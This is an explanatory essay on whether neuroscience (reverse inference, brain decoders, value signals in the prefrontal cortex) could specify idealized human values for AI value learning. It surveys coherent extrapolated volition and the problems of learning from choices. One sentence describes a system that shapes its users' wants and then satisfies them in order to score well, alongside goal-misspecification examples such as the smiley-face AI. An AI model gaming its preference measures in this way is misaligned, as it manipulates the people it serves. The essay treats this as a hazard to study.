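# Can the neuroscience of moral judgment specify idealized human values?

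## Idealized values and why people looked to the brain for them

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI system that infers what people value from evidence about them, instead of pursuing a fixed goal that its designers wrote in advance. The evidence may be people's choices, their instructions, their ratings of the system's answers or, in principle, recordings of their brains. Some researchers want such a system to act on people's idealized values, meaning what they would value if they knew more and reasoned better. These may differ a good deal from what people want today. Since about 2010, several writers have suggested that neuroscience could help specify idealized values precisely enough for a machine to compute or learn them.

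These researchers worry about fixed goals because a powerful machine would pursue them literally. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI that learns to make humans smile and then covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) applied the same test to a goal taken from neuroscience. On the account they cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to sensations. A machine told to maximize that gloss could use drugs or surgery to attach it to one easily supplied experience, such as lying still on the ground. Even if the neuroscience behind such a goal were perfectly accurate, hardly anybody would want the outcome.

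If a machine learns its goal from people, nobody has to write the goal by hand, but someone still has to decide what the machine should learn. In practice, researchers mostly choose preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and classifies 82% as letting preferences stand in for values and 79% as neither defining nor describing values. These figures are rough, partly because the sample comes from papers that cite four well-known ones, mostly about training on human feedback, which tilts it towards preferences. Pairs of annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value.

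### Why current choices are a poor target

People's choices are often inconsistent. Economists describe a consistent chooser with a utility function, a rule *u* that gives each option a number so that the person always picks the option with the higher number. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference entry, gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits this person, because *u*(onions) > *u*(pineapple) > *u*(mushrooms) > *u*(onions) would require *u*(onions) to be greater than itself. Experimenters can produce such cycles by picking three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

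Choices also depend on beliefs, many of which are false. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point to surveys in which typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. Someone who gives to charity because of such a belief has shown a preference for what they thought the money would do, which may be quite different from what it does.

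People also make choices that they do not stand behind. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicts what a user will engage with, would have shown them, and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated both sets in random order. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed keeps people on the site longer.

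The survey answers are not necessarily users' true values. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt the feed from the tweets users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the new feed may have leaned further towards opinions users already held. Young American adults who designed news feeds for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought engagement metrics persist because they suit the platforms, not because they reflect what users value. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form some of their preferences while interacting with the system itself, a problem that better surveys would not solve. A system that shaped what its users want and then supplied it would do well on any measure of satisfied preferences.

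Kazeev and Phan respond by abandoning aggregated preferences as the target. They would require AI to be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful, as measured against outside standards. Idealization still derives the target from people's own wishes, but tries to correct those wishes.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Idealized value extrapolation means working out what a person or group would value under better conditions, such as fuller information and more reflection. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), on which an AI would act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. The extrapolation asks what we would wish under four conditions:

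- if we "knew more". Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, where he thinks it is. The diamond is in box B, and if Fred knew that, he would ask for box B.
- if we "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought they would see, and prefer, a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear.
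- if we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
- if we "had grown up farther together". People form their values in company, so the extrapolation should not model what each of them would become alone in a padded cell.

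The diamond case is easy because a fact corrects Fred's choice of means without changing his goal. In the murder case, somebody has to decide that the extrapolation weakens his hatred and keeps his moral belief, when it could have done the reverse. Yudkowsky's grounds for this decision are that Fred wants to become someone who does not hate, and that this wish would deepen as he matured.

In this scheme, agreement also depends on how strong and consistent people's preferences are, not just on how many people share them. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, self-contradictory one held by 60%. Yudkowsky requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the extrapolation becomes too unpredictable or contradictory, he wants the AI to stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut down.

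Brain data can serve as an input to what Yudkowsky calls the dynamic, a procedure that takes in knowledge about a person and returns a construal of that person's volition. In symbols, *V* = *D*(*b*, *k*), where *V* is the construal, *D* is the dynamic, *b* might be a complete readout of Fred's brain state, and *k* is whatever else the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond. Better neuroscience improves *b* and may show which operations on *b* make psychological sense, but it does not choose *D*. Yudkowsky warns of a procedure that pictures Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. That procedure could also be called a volition-extrapolating dynamic, although Fred would object.

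CEV is one of the ideal-preference, or full-information, theories, which hold that what is good for a person depends on what that person would want under improved conditions. Richard Brandt published an influential version in 1979, and Peter Railton published another in 1986. Muehlhauser and Helm arrive at this kind of theory through second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. A person can adjust particular desires and general policies about desires until they fit each other, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Critics doubt that information and reflection would lead everyone, or even one person, to a single answer.

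According to Arbital, CEV is a target for a very advanced AI whose builders already know how to align it, and a bad choice for a first attempt. Looser versions of the idea appear in current work. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model should behave, refers to a "basin of consensus" that might emerge as humanity's moral traditions grow in ways their adherents endorse. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV as a forerunner but drops the assumption that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

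### The case for starting from the brain

Muehlhauser and Helm argued that people cannot simply report the values from which an extrapolation should start. In one experiment they cite, participants pointed to the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few noticed the switch, and those who missed it explained a choice they had not made. Some praised the smile of the woman in the photograph, though they had picked a solemn face. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite a patient whose brain hemispheres could no longer communicate. His right hemisphere received the written command "walk" and he got up. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no access to the command, and he explained that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

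Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main task, each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then stated how much weight each attribute had carried. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices. Stated and fitted weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Excluding people who had used a single attribute lowered these figures only slightly. Outside observers who saw all the same choices did worse, so the participants probably had some introspective knowledge of their weights. Participants were much less accurate about the shortcuts they had used to turn weights into a decision.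 Earlier work typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools.

Renting a home is an easier case than ethics, and these reports match the choices people made, which may not be the choices they would endorse on reflection. Even so, the results weaken the 2012 argument, because if a questionnaire can recover most of the weights behind a choice, a brain scan is useful only if it adds something the questionnaire misses.

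Muehlhauser and Helm also argued that valuation in the brain is complicated. Experiments on primates had located neurons whose firing rates encode the expected subjective value of each available action, meaning its expected worth to the individual. Several processes contribute to that value. Some store the past results of an action and others predict its outcomes. The brain may also value an object by adding up values for its properties, and the total shifts with a reference point, such as where the person is looking or whether they own the object. Muehlhauser and Helm inferred from this that human values are very hard to specify directly, and that neuroscience has data that armchair philosophy lacks.

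Their proposal follows from both arguments. Economists, neuroscientists and AI researchers would extend existing methods to extract preferences from "human behavior and brain activity", and philosophers and mathematicians would develop the algorithms that extrapolate them. Muehlhauser and Helm also conjectured that one of the brain's valuation systems contains a consistent utility function that is not apparent from behaviour. Recovering it would be "only a preliminary step". But if values in the brain are as unstable and context-bound as they report, an accurate readout will be too. They expected extrapolation to make values simpler and more consistent, and gave reasons why it might, but no evidence that it does.

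Similar ideas circulated on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The post *extrapolating values without outsourcing* divides CEV into a problem for cognitive neuroscience (how humans make choices), a conceptual problem (how that decision procedure would look after idealization by its own criteria) and the building of the AI. It objects to plans that leave the whole question to simulated copies of human thinkers. The post suggests that designing an AI friendly to the worm *C. elegans* would start with working out the worm's decision procedure, and that the human case is the same kind of problem, though far harder. A forum commenter later recalled having called CEV an exercise in applied neuroscience around 2010, and regretted that researchers had not taken that path. Under this approach, scientists would study how human decision-making works in general and would not need to scan everyone's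 brain.

### Four jobs for a brain-based specification

Muehlhauser and Helm ended with open questions, including which extrapolation algorithm to use, whose values to extrapolate, and how to derive a coherent set of values from the brain's valuation processes. Anyone using brain data to specify idealized values would have to answer these questions.

1. Identify the quantity that counts as value. Pleasure, wanting and considered approval can come apart. One of Arbital's examples is a vegetarian to whom pepperoni pizza would taste best, and who would not thank anyone for serving it.
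2. Choose among competing systems. Where habit favours one action and planning favours another, the specification has to say which verdict counts, or how much each counts.
3. Handle differences between people. This takes a rule about whose values to include and, if strong preferences may outweigh weak ones, a common scale on which to compare strength.
4. Fix the direction of idealization. More knowledge is fairly uncontroversial. Arbital also lists more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some gain in self-control, which leaves open which parts of the self should control the others.

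Experiments can inform every one of these jobs. They can show, for example, that two valuation systems disagree and when each prevails. But concluding that one of them represents what the person really values requires a normative assumption, a premise about what is good, rational or authoritative that the data do not establish.

### How researchers measure valuation in the brain

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, blood flow to the area increases and brings more oxygen than they use. The scanner detects this change because blood with oxygen behaves differently in a magnetic field from blood without it. The signal is therefore an indirect measure of neural activity. It peaks about five seconds after the activity, and each unit of the image is typically a cube a few millimetres wide that contains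 hundreds of thousands of neurons. In a valuation study, researchers usually estimate the subjective value of each option from a person's choices, then look for places in the brain where the signal rises and falls with that value.

Single-neuron recording is far more precise, using a fine electrode to register the firing of individual cells millisecond by millisecond. Because it requires surgery, the subjects are mostly monkeys and, occasionally, patients who already have electrodes implanted as part of epilepsy treatment. Both methods show what activity accompanies a judgment but not, on their own, whether the judgment depends on it.

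To test whether a brain region contributes to a moral judgment, researchers compare people before and after a disturbance to the region, or people with and without one. Lesion studies examine patients with damage to a region from a stroke, tumour or injury. If their judgments differ from those of otherwise similar people, the region probably contributes to the judgment, although natural damage seldom stops at an anatomical border and the rest of the brain may have adapted. In brain stimulation studies, the experimenter decides who receives the disturbance and when. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil near the scalp to induce brief currents in the tissue below, and transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the head. Both act most directly on the outer surface of the brain and cannot easily target deep structures selectively.

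Four brain regions appear repeatedly in this research. Each is involved in many kinds of task, but the table lists only the role most relevant to valuation and moral judgment.

| Region | Location | What researchers associate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) | Behind the forehead, low and near the midline | Activity that tracks how much a person values an option |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) | Upper outer side of the frontal lobe | Working memory and control |
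| Temporoparietal junction (TPJ) | Above and behind the ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet | Thinking about other minds, such as what someone believed or intended |
| Striatum | Deep in the brain, with a rich supply of the chemical messenger dopamine | Learning from reward |

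## Inferring a mental process from brain activity

Brain scans can show which regions become more active while someone makes a judgment. To learn values from scans, a researcher or an AI would also have to work out which mental process the activity reflects. Neuroscientists call this step from observed activity to a particular process reverse inference. In forward inference, the experimenter deliberately sets off a process and records the activity that accompanies it.

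In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack found reverse inference in nearly every imaging paper, including his own. In one of his examples, people could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic exchange. Part of the striatum was active when the punishment was effective, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another study, suckling pups activated the striatum of mother rats more than cocaine did, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

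Poldrack set out the reasoning in three steps:

1. In this study, task A activated region Z.
2. In earlier studies, region Z was active when people used process X.
3. Therefore, people used process X in task A.

The conclusion does not follow, because other processes may also activate region Z. Rain comes with clouds, but a cloudy sky does not prove that it is raining. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid if only process X activated region Z, but most brain regions are active during more than one process. Poldrack still treated reverse inference as evidence that can be strong or weak, and tried to measure its strength.

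### How much activity in one region can show

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a process occurred, given that a region was active. If *M* is the mental process and *A* is the activity, then

*P*(*M* | *A*) = *P*(*A* | *M*) × *P*(*M*) / [*P*(*A* | *M*) × *P*(*M*) + *P*(*A* | not *M*) × *P*(not *M*)]

Here *P*(*M*) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan. *P*(*A* | *M*) is how often the region is active when the process occurs, and *P*(*A* | not *M*) is how often it is active when the process does not occur.

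Suppose the prior probability that the process is occurring is 0.5, and the region is active in 70% of cases with the process. If the region is also active in 50% of cases without the process, seeing activity raises the probability only to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25), or 0.58. If it is active in just 10% of those cases, the probability rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or 0.875. Activity is stronger evidence in the second example because the region is more selective, meaning that it is seldom active without the process.

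The prior also matters a great deal. If the prior is 0.1, activity in the selective region raises the probability of the process to 0.44, so the process probably did not occur.

To estimate how selective a real region is, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He examined the familiar inference that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, indicates language processing. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). With these counts and a prior of 0.5, activity in the region raises the probability of language processing to 0.69, while inactivity lowers it only to 0.47.

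Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. By convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. Poldrack's result for Broca's area was 2.3. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence. A cube 4 mm wide, centred on the same point, gave a factor of 4.5, while a 40 mm cube gave 1.7. Researchers often define Broca's area as a region with about the volume of a 28 mm cube.

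These figures are only rough. The philosophers Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, object that many entries in the database may repeat the same or similar tasks, so they should not count as independent evidence. Poldrack was more concerned that BrainMap sorted experiments under broad headings such as language, attention and reasoning, which are unlikely to match the way the mind is organized. A database with one heading for emotion could not help researchers distinguish liking something from approving of it on reflection, and a specification of idealized values would need that distinction.

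### The regions in Greene's studies

The best-known reverse inference in moral psychology comes from Joshua Greene and colleagues, who in 2001 scanned people while they judged moral dilemmas. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and Greene's group inferred that emotion drives the usual refusal to push.

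Klein (2011), in *The dual track theory of moral decision-making*, compared these claims with later imaging work. He concluded that none of the cortical areas in Greene's studies is specific to emotion or to cognition, because each is active in many tasks of both kinds. He also argued that a difference in activity between two types of dilemma is not strong evidence for two separate kinds of moral reasoning. In his view, moral decisions seem to rely on a common network for self-projection, the ability to imagine being in other situations and seeing them from other points of view. If so, the scans may show people imagining the scene on the bridge, whether or not emotion determines their answer.

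Díaz (2019), in *Using fMRI in experimental philosophy*, tested the inference quantitatively with Neurosynth, an automated database of the locations of activity reported in fMRI papers and the words in their abstracts. Given activity at some location, Neurosynth estimates the probability that a term such as "emotional" appears in the paper's abstract. Díaz entered the locations that Greene's group had reported. Of the areas the group had linked to emotion, only one, in the medial prefrontal cortex, was consistently associated with emotion in the database, and it was at least as closely associated with many other things. The table gives some of his results, with the Bayes factor that each probability implies.

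| Term | Probability of the term, given activity in the area | Implied Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mentalizing (thinking about other minds) | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| Belief | 0.84 | 5.3 |
| Moral | 0.82 | 4.6 |
| Economic | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| Judgments | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| Emotional | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| Affective | 0.68 | 2.1 |

The probabilities add up to more than 1 because an abstract can contain several of the terms, and Neurosynth calculates each term's probability separately. They are also inflated, because Neurosynth assumes that every term starts with a 50% chance of appearing. If 10% of studies concerned emotion, the same activity would raise the probability to only about 21%. The database also counts words, which are an imperfect guide to participants' mental processes. The high score for "moral" probably comes in part from studies much like Greene's. Still, the comparison supports Klein. Knowing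 only that this area was active gives better grounds for guessing that a person was thinking about another mind than that they were having an emotional reaction.

### Choosing between two explanations

Del Pinal and Nathan think that critics ask too much of reverse inference. A researcher can use a scan to decide between two hypotheses without having to pick out one process from everything the brain can do. In the footbridge case, people may refuse to push because they apply a rule against using a person as a means, or because the thought of pushing sets off a negative emotion that blocks the calculation about saving lives. The emotional explanation requires more activity in emotion areas for the footbridge than for the switch. The rule explanation permits this as a side effect, but it also predicts activity in areas for applying rules in both dilemmas. Greene's group found more activity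 in emotion areas for the footbridge, and more in areas for working memory and control for the switch. Del Pinal and Nathan take this to favour the emotional explanation. Díaz credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with a similar reply.

This approach lets researchers ignore many of a region's other functions. The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to threats, also responds to odours, faces and sexually arousing images. Neither trolley dilemma involves odours, so the amygdala's response to them is no reason to doubt that its activity reflects emotion in this comparison. Del Pinal and Nathan contrast this with a notorious study of American swing voters, whose amygdalas became more active when they saw Mitt Romney. The researchers took this as a sign of anxiety or a similar emotion, but Romney may just have been less familiar or better looking than the other candidates.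 The researchers could have checked by including videos of handsome celebrities and handsome strangers.

They also answer the objection that reverse inference is circular. According to this objection, researchers must assume that a task involves emotion to find the brain areas for emotion. They reply that researchers can first link brain areas to emotion using simple nonmoral tasks, such as showing people something disgusting, and then apply those links to the moral dilemmas.

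The reply works well for odours and faces, but it is a weaker answer to Klein and Díaz. Someone who imagines shoving a stranger to their death may well think more about that stranger's mind than someone who imagines pulling a lever. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out thinking about other minds, which is the most awkward alternative because the medial prefrontal activity suggests it most strongly.

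Díaz also objects that emotion and rule-following can occur together. Suppose the footbridge always upsets people if the emotional explanation is true, and upsets them 80% of the time if the rule explanation is true, since breaking a rule against killing is upsetting. Even a perfect detector of emotion would then raise the probability of the emotional explanation from 0.5 to only 0.56. To make progress, researchers would need good evidence that people were not applying a rule. In Neurosynth, Díaz found 790 studies associated with "emotion" but only 141 with "rule", and the areas that were less active for the footbridge had no consistent association with rules, so their lower activity is little evidence of whether people were following one.

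Del Pinal and Nathan accept that the scans alone do not settle the matter, and they also rely on lesion studies and behavioural experiments. Their method is probably the best use of reverse inference for testing a theory of how people make moral judgments. It is less clear how it would help an AI learn a particular person's values, because someone first has to narrow the possibilities to two or three explanations that predict different brain activity, and values usually have far more possible explanations than that.

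### Decoders that use the whole pattern

Poldrack's own solution, proposed in *Inferring Mental States from Neuroimaging Data* (2011), was to stop relying on single regions and move to large-scale decoding, in which researchers use data from many tasks to test how well patterns of brain activity predict mental processes.

A decoder is a program that learns to predict a label from brain data. An fMRI image is a long list of numbers, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, one for each small cube of the brain. The researcher supplies images with labels, such as "thinking about yourself" and "thinking about someone else". A simple decoder then finds weights and a constant, *b*, for a score, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*, so that images with one label tend to score above zero and images with the other below it. The researcher tests the decoder on images that were not used to train it. The result directly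 measures how well the pattern of brain activity predicts the label, which a standard comparison of two tasks does not do.

Whole patterns of brain activity can contain much more information than activity in single regions. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026) describes a decoder for how people adapt their thinking about another person's mind. When the researchers restricted it to regions known for social thinking, accuracy fell substantially, to a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual values. Only two individual regions did better than chance, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.24.

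*Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* points out that decoding is still a form of reverse inference. A decoder may learn the pattern that appears when people report anxiety, but if the same pattern also appears in other states, its presence does not show that someone is anxious. Díaz thinks this problem is worst for complicated tasks. A decoder can tell whether a person is looking at a shoe or a bottle because the two tasks differ in little else. If a decoder trained on emotional and unemotional tasks labels a moral dilemma "emotional", the dilemma may resemble the emotional tasks in some other way, such as how much imagination it takes.

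Decoders can also fail outside the setting they were trained in. In 2017, *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reported little evidence that the most accurate decoders would work at new research sites, with new experimental designs or in new populations.

### Decoding moral reactions

Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, tried to decode moral judgments as a step towards chatbots that learn from users' brains. People who train chatbots usually rate or rank whole answers, which does not show what they disliked or where. Gherman and Zander hoped brain signals could show a person's reaction to each part of a text as they read it. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and tracks changes over milliseconds, much faster than fMRI.

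Gherman and Zander analysed data from 13 students, whom they had selected by questionnaire for egalitarian views on race, gender and sexuality. The students watched 16 news clips on related topics and, after each clip, read ten comments one word at a time. The last word determined the comment's moral position, as in "Women in Iran deserve more independence". The students then pressed a button to show whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. In a separate task, they read true and false statements of fact. For each student, the researchers trained decoders on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%.

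| What the decoder had to distinguish | Average accuracy in training (cross-validated) | Average accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Morally charged words and neutral words | 78% | 76% |
| Moral agreement and moral disagreement | 49% | 52% |
| True and false statements of fact | 66% | 62% |

Guessing would score about 50% on each. The decoders could therefore detect morally charged words, but not whether the reader agreed with the comment. An earlier analysis of two other EEG datasets had also failed to separate these reactions.

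Even the 78% may partly reflect the study's design. The morally charged words came at the end of the sentence, after a pause, and stayed on the screen for a second and a half, while the neutral words came in the middle and passed more quickly. Morally charged words also carry more emotion and more of the sentence's meaning. Gherman and Zander acknowledge that comparing agreement with disagreement is a more direct test of moral processing, and the decoders failed that test. The study used only 13 people and one fairly simple decoding method, so this failure does not show that the task is impossible. But a system that can detect only that a topic matters to someone, and not which side they are on, provides very little information about their values.

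Gherman and Zander did not test whether a decoder trained on some people works on others, but they note that current systems need a long calibration for each person, task and type of electrode. Research on other mental processes gives mixed results. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2025) describes an EEG decoder that sorted videos into 13 categories based on the viewer's brain activity. It was right 72% of the time when training included data from every viewer, but only 24% of the time for viewers whose data were left out of training. Chance was about 8%, so some of what it learned carried over to new viewers.

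Some fMRI decoders generalize much better. *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* (2026) pooled data from 232 people in five studies, including adolescents and psychiatric patients. It trained decoders on data from all but one site and tested them on the remaining site. Average accuracy ranged from 83% to 96%, depending on which kinds of thinking the decoder had to tell apart, compared with 50% for guessing. This weakens the general objection that decoders work only in the laboratory that built them. However, all participants did the same sort of task, judging whether traits described themselves or someone else, and the decoders identified whom people were thinking about, not whether they approved. Decoders with good average accuracy may also fail for particular individuals, whose scans can vary from one session to the next.

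### A decoder learns its labels

Better scanners and larger datasets may well solve some of these problems. Another limit comes from how researchers train decoders. A decoder needs labels, and a researcher who wants to decode values has to take them from what people do or report, such as their choices, ratings or button presses.

A decoder that minimizes its squared errors learns to predict the average label that goes with a pattern of brain activity. Suppose that each label *y* is the sum of a true value *v* and an error *e*. For a brain pattern *x*, the best possible decoder then returns

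*E*[*y* | *x*] = *E*[*v* | *x*] + *E*[*e* | *x*]

where *E* means the average. If people sometimes press the wrong button by accident, the errors tend to cancel out, and with enough data the decoder may be more accurate than any single answer. This is a real advantage. But if people regularly claim to care more about the environment than they do, the second term does not disappear, and the decoder learns to predict the exaggeration too. More data only makes it better at doing so.

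The equation also assumes that there is a true value to recover, but the training data contain only *y*, so someone has to decide which part of *y* is error. Twitter users, for example, engaged with political posts that they said they did not prefer when asked. Researchers could train one decoder to predict engagement from brain activity and another to predict stated preferences. Both might be highly accurate, and their predictions would sometimes conflict for the same post. Comparing their accuracy would show which label is easier to predict from the brain, but not which is the better guide to what people value.

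Gherman and Zander made such decisions in their study. They labelled each comment in advance according to what egalitarian students should think of it, and removed trials in which a student's answer did not match the label, about 10.5% of the data. This is reasonable in a feasibility study that needs clean examples. But a student's sincere disagreement with an egalitarian comment would have been evidence about that student's values, and the decoder never received those trials.

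A researcher could instead collect labels under better conditions, for example by asking people to judge a case again after they have learned the facts and heard the arguments on each side. A decoder might then learn to predict these later judgments from brain activity recorded beforehand. If it predicted them more accurately than a questionnaire, it would help with cases that people have not had time to think through. Before training the decoder, the researcher would still have to decide which facts and arguments to give people and how long to let them reflect, because those decisions determine the labels.

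## Value signals in the prefrontal cortex and striatum

Most neuroscientists who look for values in the brain use people's choices to label brain activity. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, come up repeatedly in their studies. Some researchers think these regions represent the value of everything a person cares about on one scale. Such a scale would be very useful for specifying values, since it would show how a person weighs money against friendship or comfort against honesty. Researchers still dispute whether moral values are on the same scale.

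### How researchers find a value signal

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between 20 Swiss francs today and a larger sum later. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, used a task like this, with later sums of up to 120 francs and delays of up to 180 days. A common model of such choices gives the later sum a subjective value of

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

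where *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay in days and *k* measures the person's impatience. If *k* is 0.02, then 60 francs in 100 days is worth 60 / 3, or 20 francs today, and the person should find the two options equally good. For a more patient person with a *k* of 0.005, the same offer is worth 40 francs.

Real people do not always pick the option they value more, so the model also needs a rule that turns values into probabilities. A standard rule is

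*P*(later) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*V* − 20)))

where *β* reflects how reliably the person picks the better option. If *V* is 20, the probability of waiting is 0.5. If *V* is 40 and *β* is 0.1, it is 0.88. A computer searches for the *k* and *β* that make the person's actual choices most probable.

The fitted model supplies a value for every offer the person saw in the scanner. For each small cube of the brain, the researcher then estimates

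signal = *a* + *b* × *V* + other terms + noise

after allowing for the delay in blood flow. The other terms cover things that might be confused with value, such as how long the person took to answer. If *b* is reliably above zero across participants, activity in that part of the brain rises with subjective value. Because *k* differs from person to person, researchers can also check whether the activity follows what the offer is worth to the individual or just the number of francs on the screen.

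Other studies use an auction. Each participant bids on an item, and then a price comes up at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant buys the item at that price. The bid affects whether people buy but not what they pay, so they do best by bidding the most they would be willing to pay. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, combined 24 fMRI studies that used this auction (731 participants in total) and found that activity in the left vmPFC rose with willingness to pay.

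Both methods define value by what people choose or bid. If someone chooses impatiently and regrets it, the impatience still counts in the model as part of what they value, and the researcher then looks for brain activity that matches the model's values.

### Where activity follows value

The largest body of evidence comes from *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013), which combined 206 fMRI studies with a total of 3,857 participants. The outcomes in these studies included money, drinks, pictures and social feedback. Bartra and colleagues kept reverse inference out of the data by accepting a comparison only if they had grounds other than the scan for thinking that participants preferred one outcome to the other. For example, they left out one study's conclusion that the reward value of seeing a face depended on how its attractiveness combined with the direction of its gaze,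 because the study inferred this from activity in the striatum.

For each kind of effect, the table shows the share of studies that reported a peak of activity in each region, out of all the studies that reported that effect anywhere in the brain.

| Type of effect | vmPFC | Striatum |
|---|---|---|
| More activity for higher value | 112 of 200 (56%) | 145 of 200 (73%) |
| Less activity for higher value | 12 of 77 (16%) | 22 of 77 (29%) |
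| More activity for higher value, while considering a decision | 22 of 27 (81%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| More activity for higher value, on receiving the outcome | 72 of 140 (51%) | 97 of 140 (69%) |
| The same, for money only | 46 of 82 (56%) | 57 of 82 (70%) |
| The same, for things people enjoy directly, such as drinks, music and attractive faces | 17 of 33 (52%) | 19 of 33 (58%) |

The second row matters because some regions respond to how important something is, whether good or bad, which researchers call salience. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, tended to be more active for large gains and large losses than for small ones. In a study that offered only rewards, salience and value would look the same, and an AI that learned from such a study might mistake something very bad for something good.

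The vmPFC showed little sign of this problem, but the results for the striatum were mixed. Activity in the front, lower part of the striatum mostly followed value, while parts further back and higher up showed both patterns. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, a later study of 18 people, found that activity in the vmPFC varied with value but not detectably with salience, while activity in the ventral striatum varied with both. The striatum's response to an outcome also depends on what the person expected, because the region helps people learn from prediction errors. The vmPFC is therefore probably the better place to look for a plain value signal, at least while someone is making a decision.

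The percentages describe how consistently studies report activity in a region, not how strong the activity is or how well it predicts a choice. Nearly half the studies that found a value effect somewhere in the brain reported none in the vmPFC. Small samples, with a median of 17 participants, may partly explain this. Bartra and colleagues left out studies of physical pain and of drugs, so the results provide little evidence about how people value relief from suffering.

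### One scale for every kind of good

The common-currency hypothesis holds that the brain compares unlike options, such as a meal and a concert ticket, by giving each a value on a single scale. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, drew on their own meta-analysis to argue that a subregion of the vmPFC is the main area for this scale. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines the currency more exactly as one continuous dimension that represents whether each option is good or bad and by how much. A ranking would not qualify, because ranking honesty above comfort does not show how much comfort someone would give up for a little more honesty.

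In an experiment by Chib and colleagues, which *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* summarizes, activity in one part of the vmPFC followed willingness to pay for money, trinkets and snacks. This overlap is fairly weak evidence that the brain values different goods on a common scale, because within a single cube of an fMRI image, one set of neurons could respond to snacks and a neighbouring set to trinkets. Experiments in which people trade one good for another provide better evidence. In one that *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes, activity in the rear part of the vmPFC tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for views of attractive faces. The review still questions whether a common currency exists.

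Sripada adds a theoretical argument for a common scale. Without one, the brain would need a separate record for each pair of goods of how much of one to trade for the other, and would have to revise many of these records whenever one good changed. If a food stopped being nourishing, a brain with a common scale could lower that food's value and leave the other values alone.

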